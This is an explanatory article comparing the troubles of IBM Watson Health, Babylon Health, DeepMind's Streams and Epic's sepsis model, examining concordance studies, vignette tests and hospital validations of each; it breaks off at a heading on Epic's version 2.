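# IBM Watson Health compared with Babylon Health, DeepMind's Streams and Epic's sepsis model

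## Four health AI ventures and how they have been compared

IBM Watson Health was the division of the American computer company IBM that sold data, software and artificial intelligence to hospitals, insurers, drug companies and governments from 2015 to 2022. Writers about its decline often compare it with other health technology ventures that ran into trouble. These include Babylon Health, a British company with a symptom-checking app; Streams, an app for hospital staff from the London AI company DeepMind; and the sepsis alert built into the software of Epic Systems, the largest American maker of hospital records software.

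Such lists group ventures whose troubles differed in kind. IBM sold its division to a private equity firm. Babylon ran out of money. The dispute over Streams concerned a breach of data law, not the app's merits as a medical tool. Epic's model did badly in an outside test but remains in wide use in a revised form. Calling all four "failures" obscures these differences, and a lesson that holds for one may not hold for another.

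### What each venture sold, and what went wrong

Watson began as a question-answering system. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the next day IBM said in an advertisement that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021) reports in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* that the scientist behind the system was urging caution within IBM at the time.

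IBM made cancer care its showcase, with two separate products. It developed the Oncology Expert Advisor for the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which later abandoned the project. The other product, Watson for Oncology, ranked treatments for individual patients and was trained by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The health news site STAT investigated that training in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT found that doctors laboriously entered how patients with particular characteristics should be treated, and that the program applied those instructions rather than basing its advice on its own analysis of medical data. IBM executives told STAT that the product was at an early stage but improving fast, and would soon cover 12 cancers that account for 80 percent of the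 world's cases.

Later accounts often conflate the two products. Axios' *Medtech's quick-fix addiction* (2019) links the phrase "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations to MD Anderson. But *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025), which tabulates lawsuits and reported harms, puts that phrase under Watson for Oncology and lists the Oncology Expert Advisor separately.

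IBM launched Watson Health as a unit in April 2015 and made four large health acquisitions within a year, as Fortune's *IBM is buying Truven to boost its Watson Health unit* (2016) reported. They included the medical imaging company Merge Healthcare, for $1 billion, and the data company Truven Health Analytics, for $2.6 billion. The unit's general manager, Deborah DiSanzo, said the Truven purchase would make IBM "the world's leading health data, analytics and insights company." The acquired businesses already had products and revenue, as Dark Daily's *Wall Street Journal Reports IBM May Sell Watson Health* notes but many retrospectives omit. "Watson Health" therefore meant both a heavily advertised AI program for cancer and a collection of older data businesses, and the cancer program's problems did not necessarily extend to those businesses.

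By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was looking for a buyer for the whole division, which brought in about $1 billion a year and made no profit. The buyer was the private equity firm Francisco Partners. The January 2022 announcement, which GovCon Wire covered in *Francisco Partners to buy IBM's health care data analytics assets*, listed the data products and imaging software included in the sale. In it, an IBM executive said the company "remains committed to Watson" as its broader AI business.

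Francisco Partners completed the purchase in mid-2022 and renamed the business Merative. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Merative* pointed out that the launch barely mentioned the "Watson" part. The new company cut about 250 jobs in its first months, according to an unofficial count cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Merative, formerly IBM's health data arm, lays off 250 people*. Axios' *Merative enters next era* (2023) called the company a "hodgepodge" of assets that its owner might yet split up. In September 2025 Merative's Truven arm bought Springbuk, a health analytics company, with the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advising the seller. In late 2026 Merative was promoting a new imaging platform for radiologists and an agreement to supply its Micromedex drug information to the AI search engine Perplexity.

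Babylon Health sold access to care by phone. Its app asked patients about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised how urgently they needed care and where to get it (triage). The company's doctors then saw patients by video. Its customers were the National Health Service (NHS) in Britain and, later, American health insurers. Babylon promoted its symptom checker with a 2018 test in which, it said, the program did as well as doctors. Rajib Ghosh, a health technology consultant, recalls in INFORMS's *The Fall of Babylon* (2023) that when the company went public in the United States in October 2021, it was advertising a platform that drew on 80 billion data points. In August 2023 its shares lost nearly all their value, its British business went into administration (a form of insolvency), and the administrators sold much of that business to eMed.

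DeepMind, which Google owns, built Streams with the Royal Free, a group of NHS hospitals in London. The app alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that hospitals usually detect with a blood test. It was meant to help them respond faster to patients who were getting worse. DeepMind received some 1.6 million patient records, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Is AI as Smart as It Thinks It Is?*, and in 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by handing them over.

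Epic sells hospitals software for keeping patients' records. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside that software and scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Hundreds of hospitals had switched the model on by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test in which it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic released a second version in 2022.

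### How to tell whether a medical tool works

Validation means testing whether a tool does what its seller claims. In internal validation, the developer tests the tool on its own data, usually a portion it held back during development. In external validation, someone tests it on other patients at other sites. The difference matters because a program can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as how its doctors order tests, and perform worse elsewhere. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that internal validation "almost always overstates real-world performance" and that even one good external result does not guarantee the next.

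The Michigan test of Epic's model shows how the usual measures work. Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) sets out the counts for 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Alert or not | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, was 33 percent (843 out of 2,552). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, was 12 percent (843 out of 6,971). The other 88 percent of flagged stays were false alarms, which make up most of the alerts that staff have to deal with. A hospital can raise sensitivity by setting the alarm to go off at a lower score, but this usually produces more false alarms too.

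Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold. It is the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Writers regularly misread the numbers for these tools. Mind Matters cites Epic's AUROC as evidence that the predictions were "76 percent to 83 percent accurate," but AUROC is a different measure from accuracy. Accuracy is close to useless for a rare condition. In the table above, Epic's model was right about 80 percent of the time, while a program that never raised an alert would have been right 93 percent of the time. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* says the model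 missed about 63 percent of cases. The correct figure is 67 percent, and the error seems to come from confusing it with the AUROC of 0.63.

Missing external validation also distinguishes these four ventures less than the comparisons tend to suggest. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of published work on medical AI, found external or multicenter validation in only 15 of the records it charted in detail, or 5.5 percent. If nearly every tool lacks such testing, its absence cannot by itself explain why these four got into trouble and others did not.

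### Who compares them, and on what grounds

The most developed comparison of Watson with Babylon is *All of This Has Happened Before* (Miller, 2026), an essay published on Substack in April. It also compares them with Olive AI, which sold automation software as AI, and Carbon Health, which ran clinics and built its own records system. Telecare Aware's *The 10 point pattern of failure of healthcare tech companies* identifies the writer as Stuart Miller of Haverin Consulting, who says he has worked in the health care industry for more than 40 years.

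Miller finds six patterns in all four companies. Each company marketed its central promise, and raised or spent money on it, before anyone independent had tested it. Prestigious hospitals, investors and governments then gave the companies credibility that should have come from results. The companies' engineers knew that the technology fell short of its description; Watson, in Miller's words, was "a deterministic rule-based system sold as cognitive computing." When one product disappointed, managers pointed to another product or another country. Chief executives conceded the problem only when it was too late to change course, and an outsider such as a journalist, auditor or researcher eventually checked the claims.

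Miller's list is persuasive, but he drew it from companies he already knew had failed. Many technology firms announce products before proving they work. Without examples of firms that did this and prospered, we can't tell whether the patterns predict failure or merely describe ambitious companies. Miller's detailed evidence is in four case studies for paying subscribers, and the public essay consists mostly of claims without that support. The essay does not discuss Epic or DeepMind.

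In a November 2023 article for INFORMS, an American society for operations research and analytics, Ghosh compares Babylon with Watson in a single sentence: "we have seen such a movie play out before." He thinks both companies overestimated their AI. But his account of Babylon's losses is mostly about its insurance contracts, which covered patients in 12 states on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Babylon received a fixed sum per person and bore the loss when care cost more. Ghosh thinks its models "most likely" overlooked the housing, food and addiction problems that make these patients expensive to treat, though he admits that only the company could confirm this. Badly priced contracts could make a company fail even if its AI worked well, so the likeness to Watson remains a conjecture.

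Watson and Epic are the pair most often compared. Mind Matters linked them in 2021, remarking in passing that Watson Health's struggles should have made hospitals warier of AI hype. The pairing has since become almost routine in academic papers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) discusses both, along with screening tools from the COVID-19 pandemic, under the heading of failure "post-mortems." *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares promised figures with measured ones, using the two sets of AUROC values for Epic and concordance for Watson for Oncology. Concordance is the share of cases in which the program's recommendation agreed with that of a group of doctors. IBM publicized rates of up to 96 percent, and a later Korean study found 49 percent. But IBM's figure was for lung cancer and the Korean one was for colon cancer, so the gap is suggestive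 but does not measure a decline as two results for the same task would.

Scholars who pair Watson for Oncology with Epic's sepsis model also disagree about what the two have in common. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* attributes the problems of both to the use of tidy or historical data, which did not prepare them for live hospital work. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* attributes a different problem to each, saying that the sepsis model did not carry over to new patients and that Watson for Oncology was released with no means of learning from the doctors who used it. The second explanation better fits STAT's account of the training, in which Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from experts rather than past records.

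Yasir Tarabichi, a critical care physician at the MetroHealth hospitals in Ohio who has worked with Epic's system, rejects the analogy. In AJMC's *Using AI to improve sepsis-related outcomes by focusing less on tech*, he writes that lessons from the Watson era are "easy to overread." He argues that journalists focused on the Michigan result because it confirmed what they already believed, and ignored hospitals where the alert had helped, including his own. Tarabichi ran that project and so has a stake in it, but his point about method still holds. The Michigan study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, and a hospital also needs to know whether patients do better when staff receive the alerts.

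The better-known critics mostly draw other comparisons. The Wall Street Journal's February 2021 article on IBM's retreat treated Watson as a symptom of difficulties across the field. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's retreat from health business spotlights AI challenges in healthcare* summarizes them: data that do not represent a broad range of patients, technology companies that do not know how clinics work, goals as broad as "all types of cancer," and no common standards for collecting data. STAT investigated Watson for Oncology and Epic's algorithms separately. In Quartz, Sandeep Konam, a founder of the medical AI company Abridge, discussed Watson alongside a Google program for detecting eye disease that ran into trouble in Thai clinics, where nurses often could not take photographs of the quality it needed.

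In *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, leave out Watson and group Epic's model with two tools from outside medicine. One is a Dutch system that wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, and the other is a Pennsylvania tool for deciding which families to investigate. They argue that the sellers of all three promise automation and then, when the tool errs, point to fine print that says a human should decide.

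Streams appears least often in these comparisons, usually in connection with its data. Chief Healthcare Executive mentions DeepMind's patient records alongside Watson's difficulties at MD Anderson as examples of how hard medical data are to obtain and use. An undated Substack post, *An open letter to Health AI Startups*, briefly criticizes all four companies, IBM for how it promoted Watson, DeepMind for how it handled patient data, Epic for how it responded to its model's failings, and Babylon for safety. No one appears to have compared the four systematically. The closest is a review, *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, which assigns three of them to different categories of risk. It uses Epic's model as an example of use before adequate outside testing, Babylon as an example of weak regulatory oversight, and DeepMind as an example of data transfer without a proper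 legal basis.

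## Tests on written cases and agreement with doctors

The makers of a medical program can test it on written cases before hospitals use it on patients. IBM and its hospital partners ran the records of past patients through Watson for Oncology and counted how often its advice matched what doctors had decided. Babylon used clinical vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented patients, each with a known diagnosis. Such tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, and both companies used them heavily in their publicity.

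### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into "recommended," "for consideration" and "not recommended." The best-known test took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India, where a tumor board of 12 to 15 cancer specialists meets weekly to review cases. In 2016, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues ran 638 breast cancer cases that the hospital had treated between 2014 and 2016 through the program. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018) reported 93 percent agreement. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

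Two of the researchers' decisions raised the 93 percent figure. First, they counted a match whenever the board's choice appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration." *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), splits the 93 percent into 62 percent "recommended" and 31 percent "for consideration." Second, the researchers asked the board to take another, blinded look at every case where it had disagreed with Watson. They had a fair reason, because treatments and guidelines had changed since 2014, but the board did not look again at the cases where the two had agreed, so the second look could only raise the score.

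Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reported early agreement rates from the project of 73 percent in a retrospective comparison and 90 percent in the headline result. IBM promoted the 90 percent figure in a blog post as the outcome of a "double-blinded study."

Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of the program, from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. A selection shows how much the answer depends on the place, the cancer and the method of counting:

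| Country and cancer | Patients | "Recommended" only | Also counting "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| South Korea, stomach | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42% | 66% |
| China, stomach | 235 | 43% | 54% |

The 49 percent agreement rate that critics contrast with IBM's 96 percent for lung cancer appears to come from the South Korean colorectal study. That figure counts only "recommended" treatments. Under the Manipal study's counting method, the Korean result is 66 percent.

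Agreement was even lower, at 23 percent, for 95 South Korean breast cancer patients. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, studied a type of tumor for which a gene test can help doctors decide whether chemotherapy is worthwhile. Watson correctly identified 21 percent of the patients who did not need chemotherapy, and 80 percent once it had the test result. Much of the disagreement therefore came from missing information. Wu and colleagues give 23 percent as the bottom of the range, although their own table includes a group of 42 Chinese stomach cancer patients for whom agreement was only 12 percent.

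*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found agreement of 81.5 percent across 1,807 patients. When only "recommended" treatments counted, agreement was 52.7 percent across 2,463 patients. Two of the nine studies came from Somashekhar's group in India, which worked closely with IBM. Those two studies included 1,000 patients, more than half of the 1,807, so the higher average depends heavily on that group's results.

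### Why agreement is a weak test

When a program and a doctor agree, both may be wrong. Watson's agreement with doctors is even harder to interpret, because doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it to recommend the treatments they preferred. Comparing it with a tumor board elsewhere mostly shows how closely that board's practice resembles Memorial Sloan Kettering's.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found that Watson agreed with doctors in 128 of 235 stomach cancer cases in Qingdao, China. In 55 of the 107 disagreements, the patient had received SOX, a drug combination that Chinese doctors use widely but Watson did not offer. The researchers calculated that adding SOX to Watson's list would have raised agreement from 54 to 78 percent, without changing what happened to any patient.

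Insurance rules could change the agreement rate just as sharply. According to Wu and colleagues, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer in South Korea fell from 64 to 20 percent after insurers began paying for newer biologic drugs. Doctors switched to the new drugs, while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. This drop does point to a real weakness, because Watson had not kept up with the change in treatment.

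Other disagreements reflect worse on Watson. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson departing from the American guidelines that IBM had largely built it on. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard treatment, which could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. In a concordance study, that case counts as one disagreement, just as it would if Watson and the doctors had chosen different but equally good drugs.

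Much simpler programs often scored higher. In one of the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, EasyOncology, which encodes guidelines as a decision tree, agreed with German doctors on 99 percent of 1,873 prostate cancer patients. That is roughly what one would expect when the doctors and the program follow the same guideline, so it is weak evidence of how sophisticated the program is.

Doctors may also agree with a program because they have seen its advice. In an American study of 88 breast cancers, blood cancer specialists agreed with Watson 61 percent of the time on their own and 89 percent of the time with its help. Breast cancer experts agreed 81 percent of the time with or without it. Watson's influence on doctors who aren't breast cancer experts could make it useful where experts are scarce, which was part of IBM's case for selling it in India and China. That influence could also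 spread Watson's mistakes, and agreement rates don't measure whether its advice was right.

None of these figures measures survival, but a few researchers did compare how long patients lived. In Qingdao, researchers entered cases into Watson retrospectively and compared patients whose treatment happened to match its advice with those whose treatment did not. The first group survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the second. Nobody in the study received treatment because of Watson, so the difference does not show that using it helped patients live longer.

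The two groups differed from the start, with early cancers (stages I and II) in 21 percent of patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and 8 percent of the rest. A large gap in survival remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage. Yet about half of the patients in the other group had received SOX, which the researchers consider a reasonable alternative to a treatment Watson did offer. It seems more likely that many of these patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed than that their treatment was worse. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about survival results in colorectal cancer. To find out whether Watson helped patients live longer, researchers would have had to assign some patients at random to doctors who used it.

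### Babylon's symptom checker and its 2018 test

Babylon's program had a different job from Watson's, but it also relied heavily on doctors' input. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a graph in which medical experts linked diseases with symptoms and risk factors. Babylon took the frequency of each disease from population data where possible, and asked several experts to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom.

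When a user reports symptoms, the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate their likely causes. A disease is more probable if it is common and often produces those symptoms. The program then asks the question that will do most to confirm or rule out the disease under consideration.

For triage, the program also needs a measure of how much harm each piece of advice could do. In simplified form, it calculates:

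*Expected harm of an action = the sum, over all diseases, of (probability of the disease × harm to a patient with that disease who takes that action)*

It chooses whichever of six options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, has the lowest total. The calculation includes a penalty for sending people to more urgent care than they need, because otherwise the safest advice would nearly always be to call an ambulance. Fixed rules override the calculation when a patient reports certain dangerous combinations of symptoms.

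Babylon tested its system on 100 vignettes written by outside doctors. General practitioners (GPs), some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Seven other GPs, whom Babylon hired for the experiment, questioned these patients and gave a list of possible diagnoses and a triage decision. Each of the seven saw between 47 and 78 cases, and the program handled all 100.

Babylon made the doctors pick their diagnoses from the list of conditions in its program so that the judges could not tell whose answers they were reading. Every vignette also described a condition on that list, which left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses, so the study did not test the program on conditions it did not cover.

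| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct condition on the list (sensitivity) | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct (positive predictive value) | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Lists rated "poor" by the main judge | 17% | 10% |
| Lists rated "poor" by one Babylon GP | 48% | 16% |
| Lists rated "poor" by another Babylon GP | 47% | 29% |

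The company bases its claim to match doctors on the first four rows, but the individual doctors' results weaken that claim. Six of the seven doctors had higher sensitivity than the program. The seventh doctor's 64.1 percent lowered the average, which would otherwise have been 87.3 percent.

On triage, advice counted as "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the minimum set by the main judge. The percentages work out to three unsafe recommendations in 100 cases for the program and 29 in 396 for the doctors. With so few errors, chance could explain the difference. Razzaki and colleagues describe the judge as independent, but in their acknowledgments they also list him among the doctors who helped write the vignettes.

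When three of Babylon's own GPs each set the standard instead, the program's safety score fell to between 81 and 90 percent, and the doctors' average fell to between 75 and 89 percent. The program still scored higher than the doctors' average under each GP's standard, so its triage advice looks roughly as safe as theirs, at least on these cases.

The ratings of the diagnosis lists are much less favorable to the program, and people quote them far less often. All three reviewers rated a larger share of the program's lists "poor" than of the doctors', and the two Babylon GPs each rated nearly half of the program's lists "poor". Razzaki and colleagues suggest that some GPs dislike long lists. Ratings improved markedly when they adjusted the program to give shorter lists, but this version also missed more of the correct conditions.

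The researchers also recalculated the results to give common diseases more weight, as in an ordinary practice. Babylon's sensitivity rose to 97.9 percent, against 85.3 percent for the doctors. But one doctor's score fell from 81 to 52 percent, largely because that doctor had missed one very common condition. A result that can change this much because of one vignette is weak evidence about real patients, and Razzaki and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly show real-world accuracy or safety.

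### The exam claim and its critics

Babylon's publicity in 2018 centered on its claim that its program had scored 81 percent on the diagnostic part of the exam that British doctors take to become GPs, where the average pass mark was 72 percent.

Babylon tested the program on practice cases, not the exam itself. It used 15 cases for the written knowledge test and 36 from revision books for the clinical skills test, and counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the program's top three suggestions. The program was right in 13 of the 15 written cases (86.7 percent) and 27 of the 36 clinical ones (75.0 percent). The simple average of those two percentages is 80.8, which is probably where the 81 came from, although the paper gives no combined score. Pooling the cases gives 40 out of 51, or 78.4 percent.

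Both figures are above the 72 percent pass mark, but the comparison is poor because that mark applies to the whole exam, which tests many skills besides diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues write that the result does not show the system could pass the full exam. They also note that Babylon had not yet released the version they tested, and the public was still using a different one.

Medical informatics researchers Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticized the study in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet* in November 2018. They pointed out that doctors had entered the symptoms, although the program was intended for ordinary people. They also objected that the study didn't test for statistical significance and that one weak doctor had influenced the averages. They concluded that the study offered no convincing evidence that the program could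 outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the program "might perform significantly worse."

The 2018 paper addresses some of this. Razzaki and colleagues had GPs play the patients so that the information on each vignette would be conveyed accurately, even if that made the test less realistic. They also called for larger studies with real patients. This is a reasonable defense of an early laboratory test, but it does not justify telling the public that the program was as good as a doctor, since much of a GP's skill lies in getting a useful account from someone who is worried, vague or mistaken about what matters.

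Babylon's diagnoses did worse in a later comparison by Stephen Gilbert and colleagues (2020), published in *BMJ Open*, which tested eight symptom checkers and seven GPs on 200 vignettes. Babylon's app included the correct condition in its top three suggestions in 32.0 percent of cases, compared with an average of 82.1 percent for the GPs. Its score was low partly because it offered no suggestions in almost half of the cases. When it did offer suggestions, the top three included the correct condition about 62 percent of the time.

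Ada Health, a competitor of Babylon's, made the best-scoring app, at 70.5 percent. It also funded the study and employed many of its authors, which is a good reason to distrust the ranking. The study found Babylon's triage advice safe in 95.1 percent of the cases where it gave any, close to the GPs' 97.0 percent. Because the researchers had no interest in favoring Babylon, this is better evidence for Babylon's triage than the company's own test.

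### A much harder test in 2026

The software has improved since then. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide what to check next. Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

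The test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult cases for teaching. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The doctor or program starts with limited information, then chooses which questions to ask and tests to order. A separate language model acts as gatekeeper and releases findings from the case file only on request. The doctor or program decides when it has enough information to give a final diagnosis.

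In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) fairly objected that the 21 physicians in the first version could not consult textbooks or colleagues, as they would at work. The published study partly addressed this. According to Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the cases, while physicians scored 22 percent unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, which are closer to everyday medicine, it scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

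The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle the hardest cases. But a lead of 47 percentage points is too large for one weak doctor or a lenient judge to explain. The study establishes that a program can now choose its own questions and tests and, given reliable answers, reach the right diagnosis far more often than generalists with reference books, which Babylon's 2018 test came nowhere near showing.

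A simulation cannot reproduce everything about real care. The gatekeeper works from a complete case file, whereas patients forget things, misunderstand questions or leave before their test results arrive. Each teaching case ends in a diagnosis, so a program gets little practice at recognizing when someone has nothing seriously wrong, and a tool that diagnoses disease too readily could send healthy people for needless tests. Doctors may also ignore good advice or accept bad advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the simulation did not establish whether patients fared better. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are turning to that question in a study of real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

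## Studies on hospital patients

Epic's sepsis model and DeepMind's Streams both ran in hospitals, so researchers could compare their alerts with what happened to patients. These comparisons are better evidence than Babylon's vignettes or Watson's agreement rates, but harder to interpret. Nobody knows exactly when a patient's sepsis begins. Doctors often start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis, and a program that reads hospital records can detect what doctors are already doing.

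### Why Michigan's result differed from Epic's

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters. The Michigan researchers tested it on patients admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. It detected only a third of the sepsis cases, and its AUROC of 0.63 was well below Epic's figures.

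Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in *Why Health AI Implementations Fail* that Epic's own evaluation method produced an AUROC of 0.88 on Michigan's data. The model's low score therefore came mostly from a stricter test rather than from unusual patients at a new hospital.

Epic and the University of Michigan used different criteria for who had sepsis and when it began. Singh explains in Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, which is little help with the cases they miss. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh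 criticized Epic for using an imprecise definition that meant little to hospitals or patients, but did not accuse it of miscalculating.

The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders, a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, an alert appears at 12:15, and at 2:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would credit the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

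Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
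| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Epic's model did no better than guessing before doctors placed those orders.

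Part of the drop occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction was evidently hard at Michigan for any simple model. But the performance of Epic's model fell further, which supports the view that it relied on the doctors' suspicions.

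Epic's sepsis alert came late in Houston as well as in Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The alert appeared in 41 percent of the visits with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

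Differences between hospitals played some part in how well Epic's sepsis model performed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients can show signs of sepsis without having it.

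### Epic's defense and the Cleveland trial

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one to reduce false alarms.

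This is reasonable advice about setting up the tool, but a weak response to the study's findings. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have increased the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC.

Epic had a better point about 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received prompt antibiotics. The company said the model would probably have caught these patients when staff might have missed them. The Michigan researchers cited the same group as evidence that the model added little, because these patants made up only 7 percent of sepsis cases. To find each of them, staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays. That might be worth doing for a disease as deadly as sepsis, if the checks are quick and earlier treatment helps.

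The best evidence in Epic's favor is a randomized trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) identifies the product as Epic's model. The trial must have used version 1, because it ran from August to December 2019 and *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes the same kind of formula.

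Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, assigned emergency patients to two groups at random. When the model flagged someone in the first group, the alert appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist received a notification. In the second group, the computer recorded the alert but showed it to nobody. The final analysis covered 598 patients:

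| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) |

The differences in antibiotic timing and in days out of the hospital were statistically significant, and doctors did not give antibiotics to more patients overall. The difference in deaths was not significant (p = 0.077). MetroHealth quoted Tarabichi in its news release as saying that survival rates had increased, but 48 deaths were too few to establish this.

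The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from the prediction. The alert brought in a pharmacist, and the median time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A risk score cannot by itself make a pharmacy work faster, so a simpler trigger with the same pharmacists might have done as well. The trial had no group to test this.

The trial and the Michigan study are compatible. MetroHealth ran the model silently for nine months to see how it performed on the hospital's patients, then used it only in the emergency department. Tarabichi believes this restriction made a larger share of the alerts correct. Together the studies suggest that a poor predictor can still be useful when a hospital has a good process for responding to its alerts.

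Results from elsewhere are mixed. In response to the 2024 Michigan paper, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence of the model's positive effect on patients. In one such study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced the alert. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that this study identified patients from billing codes, and that a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may simply record more mild cases. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

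### What Epic changed in version 2

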